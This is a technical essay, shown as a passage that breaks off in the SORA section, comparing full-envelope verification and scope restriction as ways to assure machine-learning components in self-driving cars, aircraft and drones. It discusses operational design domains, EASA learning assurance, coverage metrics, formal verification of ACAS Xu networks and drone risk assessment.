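# Verifying AI Systems Across Their Operating Envelope or Restricting Where They Operate: Evidence and Human Command in Safety-Critical Autonomy

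## Operating envelopes, verification and the question of trust

Suppose a company has good evidence that its driverless car drives safely on city streets, but little evidence about fog and none about freeways. The company can gather the missing evidence through test driving, simulation and mathematical analysis before it allows the car to drive in fog or on freeways. It can bar the car from both, so that its existing evidence is enough. Or it can leave the driving software unchanged and add a much simpler monitor, which it can check thoroughly, to stop the car when danger is close.

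Engineers and regulators face the same choice with aircraft, drones, weapons and other systems in which software acts on the physical world and an error can kill. Neural networks, which now do much of the interpretation of camera images in these machines, have made the choice harder. Aviation's methods for establishing trust in software assume that somebody wrote the rules it follows, but a neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, without written rules.

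### What engineers write down

A system's operating envelope is the full set of conditions in which it may end up operating, including places, speeds, weather, traffic and faults in its own equipment. Its operational design domain, or ODD, is the written specification of the conditions in which engineers designed it to work. The usual definition comes from J3016, published by the engineering body SAE International, which also defines the levels of driving automation. Under J3016, an ODD can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. ASAM, a standards body for vehicle development, gives the examples of a low-speed shuttle limited to fixed urban routes shared with pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system limited to four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions. Under the international standard for writing ODDs, *Road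 Vehicles*, only level 5 automation has an unlimited ODD.

The edge of the operating envelope may lie in the sensors or in the physics of driving. Hawkins's University of York guidance, *Defining the operating environment*, mentions cameras that work poorly when the sun is low and stopping distances that grow on wet or icy roads. The US standards institute NIST has proposed a separate document, an operating envelope specification, to describe the driving environment itself, because an operational design domain (ODD) expresses the manufacturer's design intent.

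The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the SAE definition for aircraft and split it into two layers. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system should work, and keeps "ODD" for the AI/ML constituent, which is the bounded set of hardware and software that contains the trained model. The constituent's ODD has to be more detailed because developers use it to choose training data. It lists each operating parameter's range and distribution, and records where one parameter's permitted range depends on another's value.

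*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives an ODD for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, on a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, no more than 4 degrees to either side, with roll and yaw within 10 degrees and the nose between level and 8 degrees down. The runway must carry its distinctive markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain.

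Writing six numerical ranges is easy, but specifying how the parameters depend on one another is much harder. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts can hardly set out such relations in advance, such as how a safe landing speed depends on weather and visibility. ODDs written by experts are therefore often incomplete. Christensen and colleagues propose computing the ODD from recorded data instead, by drawing a region of similarity around each recorded operating condition. The ODD then depends on which conditions happened to be recorded rather than on what experts foresaw.

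### Verification, validation and a safe stop

NASA's handbook for systems engineers describes verification as proof that a product complies with its requirements. Engineers prove each statement of what the product "shall" do by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Validation shows that the product achieves its purpose in the environment where people will use it. A car could pass every test of a requirement to detect pedestrians at a given distance and still fail validation because whoever wrote the requirement had only adults in mind. Because verification checks a product only against its specification, it does not reveal what the specification leaves out.

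Machine-learning engineers use "validation" in another sense, which causes confusion. Their "validation data set" is the data they use to tune settings such as the number of layers in a network. They judge the finished model on the "test data set". A developer who reports good validation results may therefore not yet have shown anything about whether the system is fit for service.

Neither activity removes the need for a safe state when a journey cannot continue. For vehicles, this state is called the minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. A vehicle may need to enter it after, for example, a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, a departure from the ODD, or a human driver's failure to respond to a takeover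 request. A level 3 system may rely on the human driver to reach this condition, but a level 4 or 5 system must reach it by itself.

J3016 is less clear than it should be about whether a car stopped in a live traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition, because it lets the answer vary with the failure, the ODD and the circumstances. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes separating the condition a system can attain from the condition one should expect it to attain. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors of an otherwise healthy car, stopping in the lane may be the best the damaged system can do, but one should have expected it to reach the shoulder, so the system has failed. Without a minimum expectation of this kind, any system able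 to stop at all would qualify as level 4. The distinction matters when choosing between verifying a system across its operating envelope and restricting where it operates. A ban on driving in fog does little if the car has no safe response when fog comes down halfway through a trip, and a monitor that stops the car needs a reasonably safe place to stop it, which an aircraft in flight does not have.

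In Hawkins's account, the maker first defines the operating conditions, then shows that the vehicle drives safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by entering a minimal risk condition. If the maker cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the conditions, the maker may have to narrow them.

### Specified, trained and encountered envelopes

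This procedure works best if the written ODD, the network's training data and the real operating environment all cover the same conditions, which they seldom do. We can therefore distinguish three envelopes: the specified envelope, which engineers define; the trained envelope, which the training data covers; and the encountered envelope, which the system actually operates in.

Dario and colleagues measured one of the gaps by checking a public training set of 12,212 synthetic runway images against their ODD. They found that 7,868 images, about 64%, fell inside it, and they discarded the rest before training. The figure partly reflects two groups drawing boundaries for different purposes. The researchers could check only the aircraft's position and attitude. The image records held no information on weather or lighting, so they could not check the ODD's "clear daylight" clause.

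The gap between the specified and the encountered envelope is harder to measure, because it consists of conditions nobody thought to list. EASA calls one form of it a "novelty", meaning an input that satisfies every parameter in the ODD but that engineers would have placed outside it had they included one more parameter. For example, if an ODD covers rain, fog and light but not smoke, a smoke-filled street on a dry, bright day would pass every check.

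Better lists would help with smoke, but Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that there is a more basic problem than missing entries. They start with ordinary machinery, for which written operating limits work well. Engineers build a component for a range of temperatures, a cheap sensor can detect when the temperature leaves that range, and a human operator understands the surroundings in broadly the same way as the designers. That common understanding is lost with a learned component in an autonomous system, because people write the ODD in human categories such as road layouts, signs and weather, while the network processes arrays of numbers. A scene that is ordinary in one description may be strange in the other.

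Their example is a photograph of street art on a building, which a widely used object detector labelled as a bus. Someone writing an ODD would have seen nothing unusual in the scene. Conversely, fog and rain are hard for people, but Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming that these conditions are equally hard for a network. The maker of the car in the opening example may have picked out fog because human drivers fear it, while the network's weakness may be some ordinary feature of a sunny street.

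Ryan and McDermid conclude from this that tightening the ODD, testing more rare cases and adding training data will at best close some gaps, and may produce false confidence. They would rather probe the trained model to find out where it works, and then build protection around the gaps that matter. Their short position paper reports no experiment, and they admit that they do not know how feasible the probing is. Dario and colleagues give a reason to doubt its feasibility. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and note that this set does not match the training distribution, since networks make errors on inputs much like their training data and give correct answers on some that are unlike it. Drawing the exact boundary of that scope would require the right answer for every possible input, which would make the network unnecessary.

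### Why line-by-line assurance does not carry over

Aviation has long dealt with software too complex to test in every state. Its main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, relies on disciplined development. It assigns software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety, and requires more work at higher levels. At the higher levels, developers break the system's requirements into more detailed ones, write code to implement those, and keep a record that links each requirement to its code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Then they run the tests and look for code that no test exercised, which indicates a missing requirement or an unintended function.

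The approach fails for a neural network at both ends of that chain. At the top, there is often no complete requirement. In their survey *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), of Airbus and the University of Toulouse, also use the runway example to explain that no text or model can describe every way a runway may appear through every sensor, in every weather and light. Developers instead collect a very large number of images and bet that these will complete the specification. Engineers usually use a network because they can't write down the rules they would need to program.

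A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers learned in training rather than from its code. A typical layer computes f(Wx + b), which means it multiplies the input x by a table of weights W, adds a set of numbers b, and applies a simple fixed function f. The same few lines of code would serve a network that finds runways and one that finds cats. The two networks differ in the values of W and b, perhaps millions of numbers that the training procedure set automatically. No engineer can point to one of these numbers and name the requirement it implements.

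The check for untested code reveals little about a neural network for the same reason. A test of ordinary code exercises some branches and misses others, but a network's code has hardly any branches. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite an earlier result in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage. A developer can therefore meet the standard's coverage target and learn almost nothing about the network. DO-178C permits some data to be classified as a configuration file, but reclassifying the weights this way does not help, because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider that impossible for a large model.

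Aviation regulators are considering networks whose weights stay fixed after training, and these will normally give the same output for the same input. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) therefore overstates the problem for them when it argues that a trained network breaks DO-178C's assumption that the same input produces the same output. The paper also quotes a better formulation from an earlier EASA project, that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". The developer knows how the network performed on a sample of cases and must infer how it will perform on the rest.

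Aircraft can still use some learned components. Dmitriev and colleagues show that a network can satisfy DO-178C at level D, the lowest level at which a failure still matters for safety. They treat the trained model as a set of detailed requirements, because the standard's objectives for detailed requirements do not apply at level D. The traceability problem remains, but developers do not have to solve it at that level. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), developers have since shown compatibility up to level C for selected uses, such as classifying runway signs, but standard methods are insufficient above that. In its 2024 paper, EASA announced that it would at first accept no learned components at levels A and B, and proposed a new process, learning assurance, to justify trust in a component trained from data. EASA (2026) has since released a further version for consultation,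 which extends to operations with no human present.

### Three positions

There are three main proposals for what should support trust once the old chain of evidence has broken. Full-envelope verification would require the maker to show, before deployment, that the system meets its safety requirements throughout its specified envelope. Scope restriction would require the maker or a regulator to confine the system to places and conditions where the existing evidence is enough, and to widen those limits as evidence grows. Run-time assurance would allow the complex function to stay unverified if a verified monitor tracks it and switches to a simpler, verified fallback behaviour when the system nears a safety limit.

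A maker can combine all three, and the dispute is mostly over which to rely on most. One question is how much evidence is enough, and whether a smaller envelope really needs less of it. Another is whether a system can recognise that it has reached its limits, which restriction requires whenever conditions change during a trip and a monitor requires all the time. Regulators also have to decide what to accept in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, when the maker cannot trace behaviour to requirements. Each arrangement gives people a different role, from a driver who must take over within seconds to an official who can close a road to the whole fleet.

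## The case for verifying a system across its whole operating envelope

A driverless car or an aircraft can do harm in any condition it can reach. Supporters of full-envelope verification conclude that a maker with no evidence about some condition has no grounds for calling the system safe there, however good its record elsewhere. They treat missing evidence as a safety problem that the maker should fix before the system operates near the public.

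An average can hide such a gap. If a runway-finding network always fails when the sun is low behind the runway but otherwise succeeds, and one landing in a thousand happens in those conditions, the network still succeeds in 99.9% of landings. Networks can also fail on scenes that look ordinary to people, like the street art that a detector labelled as a bus, so nobody can predict where the weak spots are, and the maker has to test the whole operating envelope.

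Verifying a system everywhere means verifying it throughout its specified envelope, so the position depends heavily on a good operational design domain (ODD). EASA's learning assurance is a working procedure for doing this, and it aims for models that are "robust in all foreseeable conditions". EASA (2026) explained why in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, saying that bringing in AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

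### Learning assurance from requirements to aircraft

Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down the left side from requirements for the whole system to individual lines of code, then up the right side from tests of small parts to tests of the whole. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe how EASA adds a second V for data and training, making the diagram a W. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, companies that would have to follow the process.

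The developer describes the operational domain of the whole system, then refines it into an ODD for the component that contains the network. For a landing aid, the operational domain might cover airports, approach paths and weather. The network's ODD would add image properties such as brightness, contrast and the blur from a vibrating camera. EASA lets the developer give the network narrower ranges than the system, such as stricter weather limits, if the network performs well enough only within those ranges. Specialists then review the parameters, their ranges and the dependencies between them. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA offers only limited guidance on refining the operational domain into the ODD.

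Next the developer writes requirements for the data, covering the origin and accuracy of each item, the labelling rules, and how well the whole collection fits the ODD. The developer then collects, labels and cleans the data and divides it into training, tuning and test sets. In safety-related uses, the test set may not share any data points with the other two. EASA prefers real recordings for the test set, with synthetic data where real data is hard to get, such as at the limits of safe flight.

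Before training starts, the developer also has to state a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model may perform in operation than in development. EASA takes its example from statistical learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

where the gap is the difference between the error rate in training and the error rate in operation, n is the number of training examples, and d is the "VC dimension", a measure of how complicated a pattern this family of models can fit. More data tightens the bound and a more complex model loosens it. Take a family of networks with a d of one million, and ten million training examples. The bound comes to about 0.55, so a network that made 1% errors in training could make as many as 56% in service. Bringing the bound down to one percentage point would take roughly 124 billion examples. EASA concedes the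 point, and says that for large networks such bounds are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data. A developer can get a tighter bound from the results on the test set, because that calculation does not depend on the model's complexity, but the test set then has to be large, and how large is a question about the statistical limits of testing.

After training, the developer runs the model on the test set and also checks its stability and robustness. Stability means that small fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, do not disrupt the output. Robustness concerns adverse conditions, and the developer tests it with snow and fog, inputs from outside the ODD, and "adversarial" inputs constructed to cause errors. If the results are poor, the developer revises the data or the training settings. Another round may then need fresh test data, because the developer now knows what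 is in the test set and may have adjusted the model to suit it.

Engineers then have to move the trained model from the computers that trained it to the much smaller ones on an aircraft. They convert it to another format, may simplify its arithmetic, and have to show that none of this changed its behaviour. They test it again on the aircraft's hardware, then together with the real sensors and the rest of the subsystem.

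In the last step, which EASA calls "verification of verification", the developer checks that the evidence is complete. The claim to have covered the whole envelope depends on this check. EASA warns that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives in its paper.

### Guidance, draft rules and an unfinished standard

These objectives are non-binding guidance from the 2024 issue of EASA's concept paper. The next version, Proposed Issue 03, was published on 3 June 2026 and adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA still called the document "proposed" in its paper for the September conference. EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response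 to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal would write them into the regulations for each part of aviation, and was planned for 2026 according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

Developers would normally show compliance by following an industry standard, as they do for software with DO-178C. EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing the equivalent for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but that June EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE has scheduled a supporting document,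 and a study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning, for June 2027.

The first release will apply only to levels C and D, the less critical of the safety-related levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. The strictest version of full-envelope verification therefore has no agreed method for the functions whose failure would be worst.

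The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a more basic objection, that the standard concentrates on the development process when the evidence should be about the finished model. The FAA wants measurements of the deployed model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data covers the valid inputs. This is a fair criticism of any process-based scheme, since a team could carry out every step properly and still produce a network with a weak spot. EASA's process also tests the finished model, though, so the two regulators differ more in emphasis than in principle.

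The FAA has meanwhile learned from individual projects. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The company deliberately chose a level D function that leaves the decision to the pilot. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results, and the two agreed on a way to show compliance. The case shows that a regulator can accept a learned component on this kind of evidence, but very little depended on the network being right.

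### The arithmetic of coverage

Two of EASA's objectives concern coverage, the share of the specified envelope for which there is evidence. Under DM-08, the developer should confirm that the test data covers the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Data is complete if it covers every part of the ODD, and representative if it does so in the right proportions. Under LM-16, the developer should provide performance results for all pairs of ODD parameters and check stability across the whole ODD.

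One way to check completeness, which EASA suggests, is to divide each parameter's range into bins, so that the ODD becomes a grid of cells, and count the data points in each cell. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with ten bins each give 10¹⁰ cells. At one simulated test per second, a single computer would need 317 years to test every cell once. A thousand computers could do it in under four months, which is demanding but feasible. Twenty parameters give 10²⁰ cells, which would take a million computers about three million years.

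Covering every pair of parameter values takes far fewer tests. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of bins, for a total of 4,500. Each test sets all ten parameters and so covers 45 of these combinations at once, which means a few hundred well-chosen tests can cover them all. How much testing is required and which failures it finds therefore depend on how a regulator defines "coverage". Those few hundred tests would find a network that fails whenever the sun is low and the runway is wet, but they could easily miss one that fails only when the markings are also worn.

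EASA gives no number for how complete or representative the data must be. It says that developers have to assess completeness case by case, and that most cases need extensive expert work. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have tried to supply the missing measurements in two papers from 2026. The later paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026), covers representativeness and found that one of the tests EASA suggests does not suit large data sets.

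The test is the chi-squared test, which compares the share of data in each bin, qᵢ, with the target share, pᵢ. Its result is χ² = n · Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ, so for a fixed mismatch it grows in proportion to the number of data points, n. Suppose half the data should come from the morning and half from the afternoon, and the actual split is 50.5 to 49.5. With 1,000 data points, χ² is 0.1, which is below the usual limit of 3.84, and the data passes. With a million points and the same split, χ² is 100, so a developer whose data passed could fail after collecting more.

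The DLR researchers instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), alongside a second measure, Cramér's V. In this example the divergence is 0.00005 for a data set of either size. They propose treating values below 0.05 as strong evidence of representativeness and values of 0.5 or more as putting the claim at risk, but they describe these thresholds as engineering guidelines, not regulatory limits. Their method also needs a target for comparison, which developers should take from real-world data if they can, and otherwise from simulation, physical assumptions or expert judgement, in that order. A data set could therefore score perfectly against a simulation that does not resemble real traffic.

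### A collision-avoidance test case

In their earlier paper, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (April 2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues interpret completeness strictly. Every combination of bins must contain at least one test, unless the developer can show that the combination is impossible or harmless. Their method finds combinations to remove.

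The developer first merges parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain, then studies how the remaining parameters depend on one another. Physical relations between parameters give exact rules for excluding combinations, but the developer needs the regulator's agreement to exclude combinations that are only statistically very unlikely. The developer then divides the remaining parameter values into bins, using narrower bins for parameters that matter more for safety. A program lists the combinations of bins that no test has covered, and each becomes a new scenario to run.

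The researchers tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Five variables describe an encounter:

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude relative to the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
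| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine kinds | 9 | 1 |

The full grid has 55,296,000 cells. The researchers collapsed two variables to a single bin each, which left 192,000, and applied two filters. The first removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart in altitude to meet in the time left. At 3,200 feet per minute, the fastest vertical speed in the ODD, an aircraft can close 320 feet in six seconds. The researchers count anything within 100 feet as a near collision, so six seconds before closest approach this filter keeps only encounters with altitude differences up to 420 feet. More than about 26 seconds before closest approach, it removes nothing. The second filter removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. Together the filters cut the grid by 60.2%, from 192,000 cells to 76,416.

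The paper describes this as a reduction that keeps every combination relevant to safety. That claim is sound for the first filter, which rests on what an aircraft can physically do. The second filter treats an aircraft that is below the other one and descending as safe, which is true as long as it keeps descending, but the network might advise it to climb. Testing ought to find out whether the network ever gives such advice, but the filter removes the cells in which it would do so. The largest cut, from 55 million cells to 192,000, also came partly from holding the other aircraft in level flight. This restricts the envelope, so the results cover no encounter in which both aircraft climb or descend.

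The researchers then checked existing data against the grid. They had 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, which reached 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. In the filtered grid, the data reached 2,001 of 76,416 cells, or 2.62%, so the filters had removed over two-thirds of the cells the data reached. Nobody had designed the earlier simulations for coverage, so the low figure does not count against VerticalCAS. But it does show that the size of a data set is a poor guide to its coverage. A developer could have reported nearly two million data points without mentioning that they left more than 97% of the relevant cells empty.

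With a simulator, filling the other 74,415 cells is an ordinary computing job, and the case for full coverage is strong for a system described by a few numbers. The case is weaker for larger systems, since a 60% cut would still leave four billion of the ten billion cells in the ten-parameter example. Stefani and colleagues designed parameter merging and uneven bins for such systems. In their study, which they call a proof of concept, VerticalCAS was too small to need merging, and they gave every bin of a variable the same width to keep the demonstration simple.

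They also call coverage necessary but not sufficient, because a cell counts as covered after a single test. A test reveals a fault only if it exercises the faulty part of the system, this causes an internal error, and the error reaches the output. Covering a cell ensures only the first of these conditions. In the VerticalCAS grid, a cell spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second of time, so good advice at one point in the cell does not guarantee good advice ten feet higher.

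### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification addresses this weakness by analyzing a whole range of inputs at once. The developer specifies the range and a property that the output must have. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the range, or to find an input that violates it.

A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works. Many networks use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let the input x lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the output be

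y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 0.6. The quickest method calculates the range of values at each step of the network. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. These ranges give y a lower bound of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1. The method fails to prove the property because the upper bound is greater than 0.6.

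The property is true all the same. The method lost track of the fact that both neurons receive the same x. The first neuron gives 1 only when x is 1, and the second gives 0 only when x is at most 0.5, so the two can't happen together. A more careful verifier keeps x as a symbol and splits the problem according to whether the second neuron is active:

- If x is at most 0.5, the second neuron gives 0, and y = x, which is at most 0.5.
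- If x is more than 0.5, the second neuron gives x − 0.5, and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

In both cases y is at most 0.5. This proves the property for every x between 0 and 1, which testing individual values could not do because there are infinitely many of them.

The splitting can require a great deal of computation. Each neuron that might be active or inactive doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons give 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of them by showing that many neurons cannot change state within the region being checked, and by using quick range calculations to rule out whole groups of cases. Even so, a verifier may run out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample.

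The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original logic was a lookup table of about two gigabytes, too large for typical aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues presented a verifier called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. One property was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never outputs an all-clear. Reluplex proved many of the properties, found counterexamples to others and timed out on a few. In 2019 Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer combined bounds on the output of similar networks with a model of how aircraft move, and proved that the advice would keep two aircraft apart throughout an encounter. The proof held only while the aircraft stayed within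 the assumed limits of motion, and looser limits allowed unsafe encounters.

ACAS Xu suited formal verification unusually well. Each network had five inputs, all physical quantities such as distance, angle and speed, so engineers could write "straight ahead and approaching" as a few inequalities. The lookup table also gave a correct answer for every situation. Neural networks that process camera images lack both inputs that are this easy to specify and a table of correct answers.

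Later verifiers can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually only for very small changes to one chosen image. In its 2024 paper, EASA called formal methods promising for showing robustness but said they seemed limited to such "local evaluations". In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) say that formal verification has severe problems of scale and specification when engineers apply it directly to foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that some developers now build into vehicles and drones.

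### Specifying a pedestrian

Faster verifiers would help with scale, but they would still need a formal specification to check. To prove that a network detects every pedestrian, a verifier needs a formal statement of which images contain one. Nobody can write that statement, just as nobody can describe every way a runway may appear. No known formula separates images of a person in a raincoat half hidden by a van from images of a raincoat on a hook. EASA similarly says that nobody can codify every possible background of an image.

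This is the most serious objection to full-envelope verification, because it applies even with unlimited computing power. Defenders of the approach have three replies, each replacing the impossible specification with one that people can write.

The simplest replacement is local robustness. The developer takes an image that a person has labelled as showing a pedestrian, and proves that the network still finds the pedestrian if every pixel changes by up to some small amount. The developer does not need to define a pedestrian, because the human label supplies the answer and the proof extends it to nearby images. For a small grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, if each pixel may go up or down by up to two shades, the proof covers 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ images, but to a person they would all look like the same photograph. The proof does not cover a different pedestrian, or the same one in fog. Local robustness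 is good evidence for what EASA calls stability, and a developer can add any counterexamples to the training data. It cannot support a claim about the whole ODD, because the labelled images are only a sample of it.

Simulation can cover a wider range of conditions. Because the simulator places the pedestrian in the scene, the developer has the right answer without analysing the image. The developer can vary distance, the height of the sun, rain and walking speed, divide each into bins, and work through the combinations, as in the VerticalCAS study. But a library of digital figures then defines what counts as a pedestrian, so the evidence is only as good as that library and the realism of the images. Some important features of a street scene are also hard to divide into bins. Stefani and colleagues limit their method to parameters that fit on a scale, which excludes purely categorical ones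 such as, presumably, kinds of clothing. They add that covering the input parameters does not guarantee even coverage of the network's internal representation, where very different scenes may be close together and similar ones far apart. Simulation can therefore find many failures but can't establish that none remain.

The most promising reply is to apply the requirement to the whole vehicle instead of the network. Zheng and colleagues observe that safety requirements concern objects, distances and movements, not pixels. They propose that the perception software turn images into an explicit description of the scene, and that a written contract state what this description guarantees and under which assumptions. Engineers can then apply formal proof to the planning and control software, which works with the description.

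Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It covers 5 metres before braking and 10 metres while braking, so it needs 15 metres to stop. Suppose also that the contract requires perception to report every solid object in the lane by the time it is 20 metres away, with an error of at most 2 metres. The object is then at least 18 metres away when the car receives the report, so the car always stops in time if the object stays where it is, and proving this does not require a definition of a pedestrian.

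The definition is needed again when objects can move by themselves. A car that treats every object alike will brake for plastic bags, and it will not slow down for a child on the pavement who is about to run into the road. Predicting what the child will do requires knowing that it is a child. The contract also still requires someone to show that the perception system meets its terms, and the evidence for that is statistical. Developers can measure errors on a sample of scenes and calculate a bound that holds with a stated probability, and Zheng and colleagues cite work in which such bounds vary with the situation. However, their paper is a research agenda and does not report a vehicle built and verified in this way.

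System-level proof is still better than requiring a specification for every image, because it replaces an unanswerable question about pixels with a measurable one about how often, and by how much, perception is wrong. The answer will differ between a dry street at noon and a wet one at night, so each contract has to list the conditions in which it holds, such as sensor quality and the limits of the ODD, and the proof gives no assurance outside them.

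## The case for restricting where and when a system may operate

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, conclude that an urban street produces too many scenarios to specify exhaustively. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes the same point about driving in general, and *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* warns that even a complete definition of the operating context could be intractable. Supporters of scope restriction argue that if full verification of an open world is impossible, makers should run a system only where the evidence is already good, rather than wait forever for full verification or deploy everywhere without it.

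A smaller operating domain also contains fewer hazards, and a restriction can take effect at once. A company that discovers its cars misjudge tram crossings can keep them away from tram lines the same day, whereas retraining the network and repeating the tests might take months. In the University of York guidance, Hawkins also gives narrowing the operating conditions as the remedy for weak evidence. SACE likewise allows engineers to expand or reduce the domain as they learn about the design and its failures, so the boundary is partly a result of verification.

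### What a restriction changes

A restriction can remove a hazard, reduce the harm an accident does, or narrow the range of conditions that the maker has to verify. Only narrowing the range reduces the work needed to reach a given level of verification, because the other two change what level the system needs.

If a self-driving car is barred from freeways, it can no longer run into a stopped lorry at 65 miles per hour, so its maker does not have to show that it would avoid one. The maker still has to show everything required for city streets, which is as hard as before.

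A speed cap reduces the harm that perception errors can cause. The car in the earlier braking example needed 15 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. From 5 metres per second it needs only 5 metres, and an impact at that speed carries a quarter of the energy. The perception software can therefore report objects later and make somewhat more errors without increasing the risk to pedestrians. But the car still meets the same pedestrians in the same weather, so the maker still has to measure how well it perceives them.

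A rule that the car may drive only in daylight and on dry roads could fix light and road surface at one bin each. The earlier ten-parameter grid would then shrink from ten billion cells to 100 million, and the computing time from 317 years to a little over three. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, mention the extreme case of a shuttle on an isolated track, where the software has hardly any traffic to interpret.

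One rule often has several of these effects. The freeway ban, for example, also removes every freeway scene from the test grid. Distinguishing the effects still matters, because a maker can easily claim that a restriction reduces verification work when it does not. This mistake is most likely with geographic limits. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.1.3 Defining operating scenarios* gives the example of a self-driving car that operates only inside York's outer ring road, in certain weather and at certain times of day, and never in pedestrianised areas. The limits on weather and time cut the test grid directly. The ring road boundary cuts it much less, because a single city already contains most of the ways people step off a kerb. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that some scenarios inside the boundary will go unidentified, and that nobody will have planned any protection against them.

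If Ryan and McDermid are right that people misjudge which conditions are hard for a network, a restriction may cost the company business and still let the system operate in those conditions.

### How SORA prices a restriction

Drone regulators have the most formal version of this approach. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities that drafts common rules for unmanned aircraft, publishes a method for deciding how much evidence a drone operation needs, and its *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out the current version, 2.5. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) added a European adaptation to EU guidance that September, and Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, requires new applications to use it from 31 March 2026.

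SORA covers drone operations that are too risky for the lightly regulated "open" category but do not require full aircraft certification. It excludes drones that carry people, weapons or other dangerous goods. Every operation has the same safety target on the ground of less than one death per million flight hours among people not involved in the flight.

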